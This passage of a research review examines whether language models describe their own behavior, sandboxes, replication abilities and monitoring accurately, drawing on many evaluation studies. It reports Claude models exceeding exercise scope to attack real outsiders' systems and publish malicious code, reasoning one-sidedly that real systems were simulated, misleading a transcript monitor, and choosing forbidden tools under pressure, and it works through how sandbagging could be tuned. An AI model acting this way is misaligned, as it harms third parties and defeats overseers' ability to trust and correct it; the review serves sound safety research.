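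Larger models did not clearly describe themselves more accurately. On four text-based evaluations, their direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher than smaller models' (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17), which doesn't rule out a modest improvement. Across the twelve entries, models with higher exam accuracy tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of +0.48), but twelve entries are too few to establish a trend. When shown the exact items, larger models predicted smaller models' behavior about as well as their own, which suggests a better understanding of AI assistants in general. Stronger models released since could differ.

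Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls cannot detect evaluation awareness. If a model recognizes a test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use, an honest account of its ordinary behavior would count as wrong. Of the nine combinations dropped because the behavior never occurred, eight involved the larger models. Those models may be safer, or they may have recognized the scenarios. The benchmarks are public, so the training data may have included descriptions of them, but this should have made prediction easier. Blandfort and Pawar add that they tested only brief reasoning and could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

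Correlation also ignores the overall level of a model's self-reports, which matters when comparing this study with others. A model that correctly called itself more sycophantic than its rivals, by the same amount in every subject, would get no credit for it. Blandfort and Pawar argue that the level is generic too, because other models' self-reports miss a model's behavior by almost the same average amount as its own do. But they average these errors over all the models, which makes the two figures nearly equal by arithmetic. Suppose two models give in 10% and 50% of the time, and each predicts its own rate perfectly. Their average error is 0. Swap the predictions, and the errors are +40 and −40 points, which also average 0. The study therefore leaves open whether models know their overall level, except on the forbidden-tools evaluation, where every model gave the same flat denial.

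### Models trained to have a trait

The best-known evidence for self-knowledge concerns this overall level. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to behave in a particular way. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes three settings: one model learned to prefer risky gambles to safe payments, another to write insecure code, and a third to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a target word. The training never taught the models to describe the behavior, but a model trained on risky choices still called its own predisposition "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

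Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced the effect on Gemma and Qwen models. Their Gemma model trained on gambles described itself correctly in every response, and their Qwen model trained on insecure code did so in about 85%. For the conversation game, the figure was 56% to 72%, depending on the target word and the training method. They also tried adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal state as it ran. A vector from the training on gambles made a model call its code insecure in only about 20% of responses, so a general tendency to admit faults does not explain the result.

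These self-reports pass a test that most of those in Blandfort and Pawar's study fail. A generic description of AI assistants would include writing secure code, so a model that describes its code as insecure must be drawing on something its own training changed. The task is also easier, because the model has to name one strong trait that it shows almost everywhere, while Llama had to identify the subjects, out of dozens, where it gives in more often. The result does not necessarily extend to safety training, since most of the weakened models that Kabir and Tiganj questioned still described themselves as likely to refuse.

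Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer an account of how such self-reports arise. They found that fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices had roughly the same effect as adding one constant steering vector. The words favored by the vector for safe choices included "cautious" and "lowering". On this account, training pushes the model toward the general concept of caution, which affects both its choices and the words it uses for itself, so it would not need to observe its own behavior. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* instead takes the same finding as a sign that the self-report comes partly from an introspective mechanism. Either way, the self-report is informative about that particular model.

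A constant push should help less with a trait that appears only under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. Gemma learned this almost perfectly, but when asked whether it had such a trigger, it did worse than the untrained model. Betley and colleagues had reported better results on this task, so the failure may be particular to Gemma or to the training method. Many safety rules are conditional in the same way, because they require a model to refuse some requests and help with others.

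Self-report and behavior can also change independently. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four small open models while they answered personality and risk questionnaires or played games in which each extra card or balloon pump risks a loss. Steering vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed how the models played in none of 40. Vectors built from a model's own choices changed its play in all 16 tests and had little effect on its self-description. By combining vectors, the researchers could usually make reported and actual risk-taking move in opposite directions.

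This seems to contradict Betley and colleagues, but the vectors built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. They may have captured a habit specific to that game, such as turning over more cards, rather than a general taste for risk. If so, models may be able to report a trained trait when it matches a broad concept they already have a word for, but not when it is a narrow habit.

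### Preferences that predict advice

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed frontier models which of two entities they preferred, for all 2,556 pairs of 72 possible donation recipients, and ranked the entities from the answers. In separate queries, they asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The preference and advice rankings matched almost perfectly, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less (correlations from 0.57 to 0.83).

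These correlations are far higher than any in Blandfort and Pawar's table, but the two questions are nearly the same. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" both ask for a choice between the same two names, and the advice prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have led the model to use its own preferences. The model never has to describe its behavior. Slama and colleagues also did not check whether one model's preferences predict another model's advice. If all five models favor similar causes, each model's preferences would also predict the others' advice, and the match would not be specific to any one model.

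The link weakened when the behavior was less closely related to the question. The researchers told models that correct answers on a reading test would win money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one tended to do worse for them, and two showed no clear effect. The largest gap was under one percentage point. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks with tools, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one. They also note that models may have recognized the prompts as research, and that it is unknown how this would have affected the results.

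Slama and colleagues had good reason to separate the two kinds of query. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about their intentions and attitudes toward a specific task, then gave them the task in the same conversation. Across all tasks except a test of implicit bias, self-reports correlated with behavior at +0.40, about as strongly as in people. For sycophancy, the correlation collapsed when the models got the task in a new conversation. A model that can still see its earlier answers may act consistently with them, in which case the answers influence its behavior and don't show how it would otherwise act.

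### Self-knowledge about single answers

Models may be better at predicting a single response than at describing their habits. Binder and colleagues' *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers and compared them with other models trained on the same data. The models predicting themselves did better, which the paper takes as evidence of *privileged access*, information available to the model but not to an outside observer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage when it ran the same kind of comparison on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model can work out the answer it would give and read the property off that, which may explain even a real advantage. Working out one answer helps with a single prompt, but it doesn't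 show how often a model behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that models had an advantage in explaining their own judgments, without special training. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. A second model then predicted the first one's judgment on a similar case, with and without the explanation. It made between 11% and 37% fewer errors with the explanation. For comparison, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 84% would mean 20% fewer errors. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

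This control resembles the ones Blandfort and Pawar used, and here the self-report predicts better than it does. However, the cases differed from the original in at most two features, so the explanation only had to hold for cases similar to the one the model had just decided. Some explanations failed even then. For example, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women were exchanged. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led every predicting model to the wrong answer.

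## What models say about sandboxes, replication and monitoring

A model has to use its instructions and the results of its commands to infer whether it is in a sandbox. In 2026, four Claude models did this over many hours while connected to the real internet, and each got something important wrong.

### Sandboxes

All four cases came from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first reported three of them, and a much longer Anthropic analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added the fourth that September. Each model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player retrieves a hidden piece of data from a practice network. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and in each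 one the model gained access to a system unrelated to the exercise.

| Model | What it said about the outside systems it reached | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They belonged to a simulated internet | They were real |
| Internal research model | They belonged to a sealed replica of the internet | They were real, as the model recognized near the end |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They belonged to a real company that was part of the exercise | The company had no part in it |
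| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were built for the exercise, or belonged to real participants | They belonged to outsiders |

Only the first two models mistook the internet for a simulation. The other two were wrong about permission.

Mythos 5 made the clearest error. Anthropic examined the reasoning the model wrote before each action. In 72% of cases, the model described the results it received as part of a simulation, and in 27% it didn't address whether they were real. It described them as signs of the real internet only three times, about 1%, and retracted one of those statements in its next step. The researchers then showed each result on its own to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of them probably came from a real system.

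Some of that gap would exist even if the model had reasoned well, because it had grounds to expect a simulation and the fresh copies did not. Its prompt had ruled out internet access. Anthropic adds that many of its training environments really are simulated, which may incline models toward that answer when they are unsure. Bayes' rule gives the effect of such an expectation. Write R for a real connection, S for a simulation and E for a new piece of evidence:

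$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid S)}$$

Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that its internet connection is real, then sees something 50 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. The odds become (1/99) × 50, or 50 to 99, which is a probability of 50/149, about 34%. The model could still reasonably conclude that it is "probably a simulation", but it could not reasonably treat the risk to outsiders as negligible. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability to about 96%.

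In practice, clues are seldom independent. A simulation elaborate enough to fake one well-known website could probably fake another, so the tenth familiar site adds much less evidence than the first. This is the best defense of Mythos 5, but it could only explain a slow rise in the model's estimate that the systems were real, and that estimate fell. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on a plan to publish a malicious software package, it admitted that they might in about 88% of its answers. That share had dropped to about 15% by the 250th of nearly 1,900 actions and was close to zero when the package went public.

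Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate. Mythos 5 relied heavily on evidence of this kind in a separate incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. The internet connection in that exercise was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's software project.

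In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later asked the model whether the maintainer of that project was a real person. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was invented, although human programmers commonly use such assistants. In 34% it argued that an exercise must have a reliable solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a synthetic environment, although Mythos 5 came out in June 2026.

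Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments of this sort, all in favor of a simulation, and took the one-sidedness as a sign of "motivated reasoning". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real, and people or models arguing for a true conclusion have less need of bad arguments. Better evidence for motivated reasoning is that Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

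The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When Anthropic presented a question as a private note that the test's operators would not read, the share of Mythos 5's answers that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Pressing the model made it less forthcoming. In one case, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. When Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of harm, the same challenge led it to retract the admission in 56% of cases and to stop or scale back in only 7%.

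Opus 4.7, by contrast, corrected itself when pressed. When asked whether it had authorization to access the company's system, it said yes in 75% of samples. When then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The research model likewise admitted at least some bias in every answer when a questioner described its reasoning as one-sided. These concessions were correct, but the questions were strongly leading, and a user's stated belief can also shift such answers.

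Even accurate statements about the internet connection poorly predicted what the model would do next. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from just before the model committed to its plan, and added clues that the internet was real. The model then noted that the internet might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated route instead.

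When its practice target shut down, the research model spent a long stretch testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica. In replays of that stretch, it reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. It stopped its attack when it recognized the name of a real company, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original transcript alone therefore makes the model look much more careful than it was.

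In July, Anthropic explained the attacks by saying that Claude apparently believed its targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the translation contained a sign that the model registered the environment as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the translations can contain fabricated content.

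A few incidents show that a model can be wrong about its sandbox for a whole working day despite good evidence, but they can't show how often this happens. Anthropic was looking for runs that had gone wrong, so its list would not include a model that noticed the open connection and stopped. Its widest search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, but most of those sessions presumably had no open connection for the model to be wrong about. UK AISI's 9 in 43 is closer to a rate, though it counts actions rather than beliefs. Replays can supply larger numbers, but the internet in a replay is simulated, so a model that says so is right.

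### Replication

A model asked about copying itself may answer "I am not allowed to", "I would not" or "I could not". It can get the first answer right by reciting a rule. Checking the second requires observing what the model does when it has the means to copy itself, and checking the third requires testing whether it can.

RepliBench, a set of tests that UK AISI published in 2025, measured separately the skills needed for replication: obtaining money, computing power and a model's weights, installing the weights on new machines, and keeping the copies running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models still had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

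Models have improved a great deal since. During its 2026 incident, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account. When that failed, it found a way to register without a number and kept working toward its goal for hours. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it tried to copy itself, but it was working on the kinds of tasks that held back the models of 2025. A model that answers "I could not" in late 2026 may be repeating a description of older systems.

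Models probably can't judge this skill for themselves, since the ones that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident about ordinary programming. On 499 longer tasks, the researchers asked the models to re-estimate their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models grew confident quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they failed, so after a few steps their estimates distinguished the two better than at the start. In later steps, their confidence on the failed tasks caught up, and their estimates became less informative than the first ones. Models that wrote out their reasoning at length did no better than those that didn't.

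Self-replication would also be a long task with many steps. If overconfidence carried over to it, models would answer "I could" too often. Safety training probably makes them more likely to answer "I could not", so the two errors would push in opposite directions, and the answer alone doesn't show which had the larger effect. Barkan and colleagues did not test dangerous skills, but they recommend doing so, partly because an agent that can predict which attempts will fail is less likely to be caught.

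Overconfidence makes one kind of deception harder. To support a false claim that it could not do something, a model would have to underperform on a skills test by a believable amount. Suppose it aims for 50 correct answers out of 100 and estimates that it can solve 80 of the problems, but can really solve only 60 of those. It attempts 50 of the 80 and deliberately fails the rest. Since only three quarters of its attempts succeed, it scores about 38. Barkan and colleagues expect that, in the models they studied, testers could often detect a shortfall like this.

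*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests the claim "I would not" in a way that doesn't depend on a model's skill. Each scenario gives an agent two tools that are both supposed to finish its task, one permitted and one forbidden. The instructions spell out the harm the forbidden tool would do. The dangerous ability is simulated, so a model that could never copy itself unaided can still choose to do it. Self-proliferation is one of the benchmark's four subjects, alongside cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical security. It accounts for 199 of the 979 scenarios, and 26 of those involve an agent making a complete copy of itself.

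The permitted tool always returns an error, and a series of messages puts the agent under growing pressure, for example from a deadline or a shortage of resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored worst overall, at 79% for choosing the forbidden tool under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8% to 59.3% when the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though its function and the warnings about it stayed the same. This is a problem for simply asking a model whether it would copy itself, because the question names the act, and a real opportunity might have a harmless-sounding name.

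In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models flatly denied that they would use forbidden tools in an evaluation taken from PropensityBench. Their predictions were on average 42 percentage points below the measured rates. The denials did not indicate which scenarios were riskier (a correlation of 0.00), and showing the models the actual scenarios raised the correlation only to +0.06. These figures are not specific to self-copying.

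The models made these predictions at a disadvantage because they had only the opening of each scenario, before the permitted tool had failed. A model that expects that tool to work could sincerely predict that it will use it, and Sehwag and colleagues found much less misuse when there was no pressure. "I would not" may then be roughly true as long as the work goes smoothly, but the programmer with the overnight agent needs to know what the model will do when the permitted tool fails.

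### Monitoring

Researchers have mostly studied whether models can tell that they are being tested, not whether they know who reads the logs.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios based on the UK incident. Each scenario tested alignment, meaning whether the model would keep to the limits of its assignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. It may not have suspected this during the runs, since being asked about an exercise's purpose can prompt a new guess.

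Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was due to this suspicion.

Most of the models were worse at recognizing that the internet services in these scenarios were simulated. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Every model except GPT-6 Astra described the services as real more often than as simulated, including Mythos 5, which had called the real internet a simulation during the incidents. The situations differed in many ways, but errors in both directions are a bad sign because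 no fixed correction for bias would remove both.

These figures also lack a false alarm rate, which is how often models claim to be in a test during real work. All 100 scenarios were simulated tests, so a model that always made the claim would have had a perfect score. Järviniemi and colleagues cite one such rate from OpenAI, which found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Even a rate that low matters when tests are rare. If one session in a thousand were a simulation, and a model made the claim in 89% of simulations and 0.76% of real sessions, only about a tenth of its claims would be true. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different settings.

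A model can also describe its situation correctly and act against that description. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attack on the software project did no real-world harm, but the institute wanted to know whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the attack was wrong. When a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can handle, the model summarizes its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Some copies of the model then continued the task with simulated tool results, while others answered questions about it.

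With about four clarifications, the copies that answered questions mostly said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The copies that carried on with the task still attacked in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", 3 of 25 still attacked.

Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Part of this gap between answers and actions depends on how the question is worded, perhaps because asking about harm to a real person suggests that there is one. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap, but GPT-5.5 did not.

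The copies that attacked were never asked whether the attack was harmful, so their behavior doesn't establish that they knew it was and went ahead anyway. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so in many runs the model may not have considered the issue. Either way, a programmer who pauses an agent to ask whether its plan could hurt anyone may get a correct answer and still not know what the agent will do when it resumes.

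Reminders lose their effect quickly. Anthropic replayed its Mythos 5 incident and inserted a message restating which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between.

A model's statements about its surroundings can also mislead the software that monitors it. Anthropic reviewed the Mythos 5 incident with one of its monitors, which uses a Claude model to check transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

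## Whether the questioner's expectations change the answer

A researcher could test whether a user's expectations change a model's self-reports by running the same session many times and changing only the belief or wish that the user expresses. The researcher would then compare what the model says about its sandbox, its ability to copy itself or the monitoring of its work. As of December 2026, no published experiment of this kind has turned up, though one may exist. Researchers have studied related questions, such as what attitudes models express toward their circumstances and how often they correct a user's mistake. Any conclusion about safety constraints has to be extrapolated from that work.

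Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its 2026 incident, and the model's answers about possible harm to real systems changed when a questioner promised privacy or challenged what it had said. But Anthropic did not ask about the same fact in questions that assumed opposite answers, so the results don't show whether the model would have agreed with the user either way.

### Leading interviewers

The closest test of this is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model. Claude Opus 4.7 interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, with about 25 interviews for each of 41 opening questions. Mythos 5.1 rated its own sentiment on potentially unwelcome topics from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). In some additional interviews, Anthropic told the interviewer to lead the model toward positive answers, and in others toward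 negative ones. Mythos 5.1's average rating differed by 0.69 points between these two sets of interviews, compared with 0.85 for Mythos 5 and 0.58 for Opus 5.

The interviewer's slant moved Mythos 5.1's rating by 0.69 points. That is more than twice the gap between the lowest and highest averages that Anthropic compares from the ordinary interviews, 4.38 for Opus 4.8 and 4.66 for Opus 5. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 robust to leading interviewers, and the shift is small on a scale that spans six points, but it is large relative to the differences that the ratings are meant to reveal.

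One of the 41 questions is about the model's view on having its conversations "monitored and potentially reviewed by humans". The wording presupposes monitoring and calls only for an attitude, so an answer can't be false in the way that "nobody reads these logs" can be. A user's opinion might shift a model's factual claims less than its attitudes, because a model that has the relevant information can rely on it. But a model usually has no information about who reads its logs, and then the user's opinion may be its only guide.

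Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that leading interviewers swayed later model generations less than earlier ones. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that assessed Mythos Preview in 259 interviews, found it significantly less suggestible than Claude Opus 4 on topics related to AI welfare.

The same card shows how much a model's choice can depend on who seems to be asking. Anthropic had models choose between a change that benefited them, such as more input into their training, and a small benefit to a user, such as saving several hours of work. Claude Opus 4.6 chose its own benefit 47% of the time when asked plainly, 80% when the prompt added that Anthropic's model welfare team was asking, and 90% with a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 40%, 45% and 57%. The effect of mentioning the welfare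 team on Opus 4.6 looks much more like a demand effect than the effect of the note does, because the mention only identifies the questioner, while the note offers a reason to choose differently.

### Personality questionnaires

The best-known early evidence that models adjust their self-reports to the context comes from personality tests. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland et al., 2024) used a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People generally prefer a low score on neuroticism and high scores on the rest. The researchers varied the number of items in each prompt and started a new session for every batch.

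GPT-4 averaged 3.25 out of 5 on conscientiousness with one item per prompt and 4.20 with 20 items per prompt. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average shift was 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, which would take a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. Between one and ten items per prompt, the range used to compare GPT-4 with the other models, the shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. It was generally larger in newer and bigger models.

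Salecha and colleagues concluded that the models inferred they were being evaluated. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality survey more than 90% of the time. But a longer batch also lets a model keep its answers consistent with one another. GPT-4's single-item averages mostly lay close to the midpoint of 3, so some of the shift may also be from noncommittal answers to definite ones. Stronger evidence comes from a second test, in which the researchers gave GPT-4 one item and told it that it was taking a Big Five survey. Its scores moved about as far as they did with five items. Reversing the wording of the items cut the shift from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations, so a habit of agreeing with statements could explain part of it but not all.

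This is social desirability bias, not a demand effect, because nobody had told GPT-4 which answers they wanted. It matters for safety questions because a hint about a question's purpose was enough to change the self-report. The purpose of "Would you copy yourself?" is at least as obvious as that of an item about tidiness, and one answer is clearly more acceptable.

Later studies suggest that some of what looks like a wish to impress is sensitivity to format. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites the finding of Salecha and colleagues alongside evidence that models' survey answers depend on how the options are ordered and labeled. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) gave models a questionnaire on wellbeing and found that their answers were generally inconsistent across prompts with the same meaning. Anthropic found that newer Claude models resist leading interviewers, while Salecha and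 colleagues saw larger shifts in newer models. These findings are compatible, because a model could resist a leading interviewer and still give more flattering answers whenever it recognizes a test.

### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Sycophancy research measures how models respond when a user has already stated a belief. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) labeled the claim in each of 3,298 test messages before any model saw it. Because a model should agree with a user who is right, the study counted agreement as sycophantic only when the claim called for correction or resistance. One of its five subjects was the nature of AI, which includes false beliefs about a model's capabilities.

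Across the fourteen models tested, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% when the models had no information about the user beyond the message. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, raised the average rate by 6.97 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone doesn't explain the increase.

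The user's manner was associated with a larger difference. On average, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages in which the user was defensive, wanted validation or treated the matter as settled, and with 14.0% of messages in which the user invited criticism. The messages were written separately rather than by rewording the same claims, so some of the gap may come from the claims themselves. Still, the gap suggests that "I know you're not really sandboxed" is a worse way to ask than "I think the sandbox is off, but I may be wrong."

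All of these rates combine the five subjects. The users were synthetic, and their preferences were more uniform and easier to read than those of real people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect that this exaggerates the effect of a profile. The direction of the effect is probably right, because *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found a similar effect with context from real users. An AI grader scored the responses, and it agreed with the majority of three human raters on about 92% of a sample.

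Human feedback may be one reason models agree with users about AI. Developers train models on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. For contested claims about the nature of AI, Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable response, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 11.1 points in one dataset and 12.1 in another, but −3.2 in a third, whose makers had recruited raters in five countries to capture diverse values. Whether training rewards agreement with a user's contested view of AI may therefore depend on which raters a company uses.

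AI graders can introduce the same pressure. When Claude Opus wrote a scoring guide for "social harmony", the guide rewarded responses that avoided corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model against twenty such guides, chosen because they seemed likely to reward agreement. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when trained against guides that favored the opposite values.

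Users can also assume something in a question without asking about it. For example, a user who asks "Since nobody reads these logs, can I paste a customer's records here?" assumes that the logs aren't monitored. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on questions containing false assumptions about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models left 26% to 42% of the assumptions unchallenged, slightly fewer than other models did, and the result still depended on how strongly the user expressed the assumption. A model has far more information about health than about its own logs, so it may do worse on questions about monitoring.

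A request can also contain assumptions about what the model can do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real conversations in which users asked for something the model had no means of doing. Some models refused, and some pretended to comply. A coding agent that answers "Done, I've saved a copy on your other server" may therefore be accepting the user's assumption that it can reach that server. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has a category for chatbots that misdescribe their own abilities or limits, including by promising to keep information private. Such a promise is a claim about monitoring, and it is probably what the user hopes to hear.

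Newer models may be less swayed by the questioner's expectations. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 5 also remarks far more often that it is being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would appear in ordinary use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this awareness on the model's behavior.

### Assigned roles

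The company that writes the system prompt also has expectations, and they can outweigh the facts. Among the models that Diep tested, the rate of AI disclosure depended heavily on which human career the prompt assigned:

| Role in the system prompt | Responses that disclosed being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| No role | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
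| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Diep used only one prompt for each role, and the prompts differed in more than profession. The neurosurgeon had 25 years of experience at top medical centers, while the advisor had helped hundreds of clients. The ranking may therefore reflect how impressive each biography was.

Each conversation had four questions in a fixed order. When asked first how they had acquired their knowledge, models disclosed being an AI in 3.8% of responses as the neurosurgeon and 35.4% as the advisor. The overall rates imply that disclosure averaged about 31% for the neurosurgeon and 68% for the advisor across the three later questions, which covered reasoning, limitations and how the model could justify trusting its own methods. Repeated questioning may have raised the rates, or the later questions may invite more talk about AI. Diep never asked "Are you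 an AI?", so a low rate means the models didn't mention being one, not that they would have denied it. Disclosure depended more on which model answered than on its size.

Recent models sometimes follow instructions of this kind. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 complies more often than other recent Claude models with system prompt instructions to assert something it knows is false, if it judges the falsehood to be low in harm. A company might therefore get its chatbot to falsely assure users that nobody reads their messages, if the model judged the assurance harmless.

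Developers can also give a model a role through training. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on descriptions of what they are, then gave them hypothetical choices about being modified, replaced or copied. Some of the fine-tuned models approved of self-replication more often than the originals did, and a description could have such effects even when it contained no goals or preferences. The study did not test whether the models would act on their choices, but it suggests that a model's answer to "Would you copy yourself?" depends partly on the identity its developer gave it, before any user has expressed an expectation.

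### Demand effects in people and how to bound them

Psychologists have worried about this problem in human subjects for decades. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), Martin Orne described volunteers who added up pages of random numbers for hours and tore up each finished page when told to. Orne argued that people in an experiment try to be good subjects, so they look for cues to what the experimenter wants to find and act on them. He called these cues demand characteristics.

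The effect is often weaker in modern surveys. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a randomly chosen group what the researchers expected. This did not change the results, and even paying people to confirm the hypothesis had no consistent effect. They concluded that people have a limited ability to adjust their behavior to a researcher's expectations. The finding is less reassuring about language models, because a model can easily produce whatever answer a prompt suggests and its training rewards it for pleasing people.

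A researcher can add strong cues about the expected answer on purpose instead of trying to remove every cue. Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth proposed this in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018). They told some participants that the researchers expected a high response and others that they expected a low one, and treated the two results as bounds on the response people would give without pressure. Across eleven classic tasks, mild cues gave bounds only about 0.13 standard deviations apart on average.

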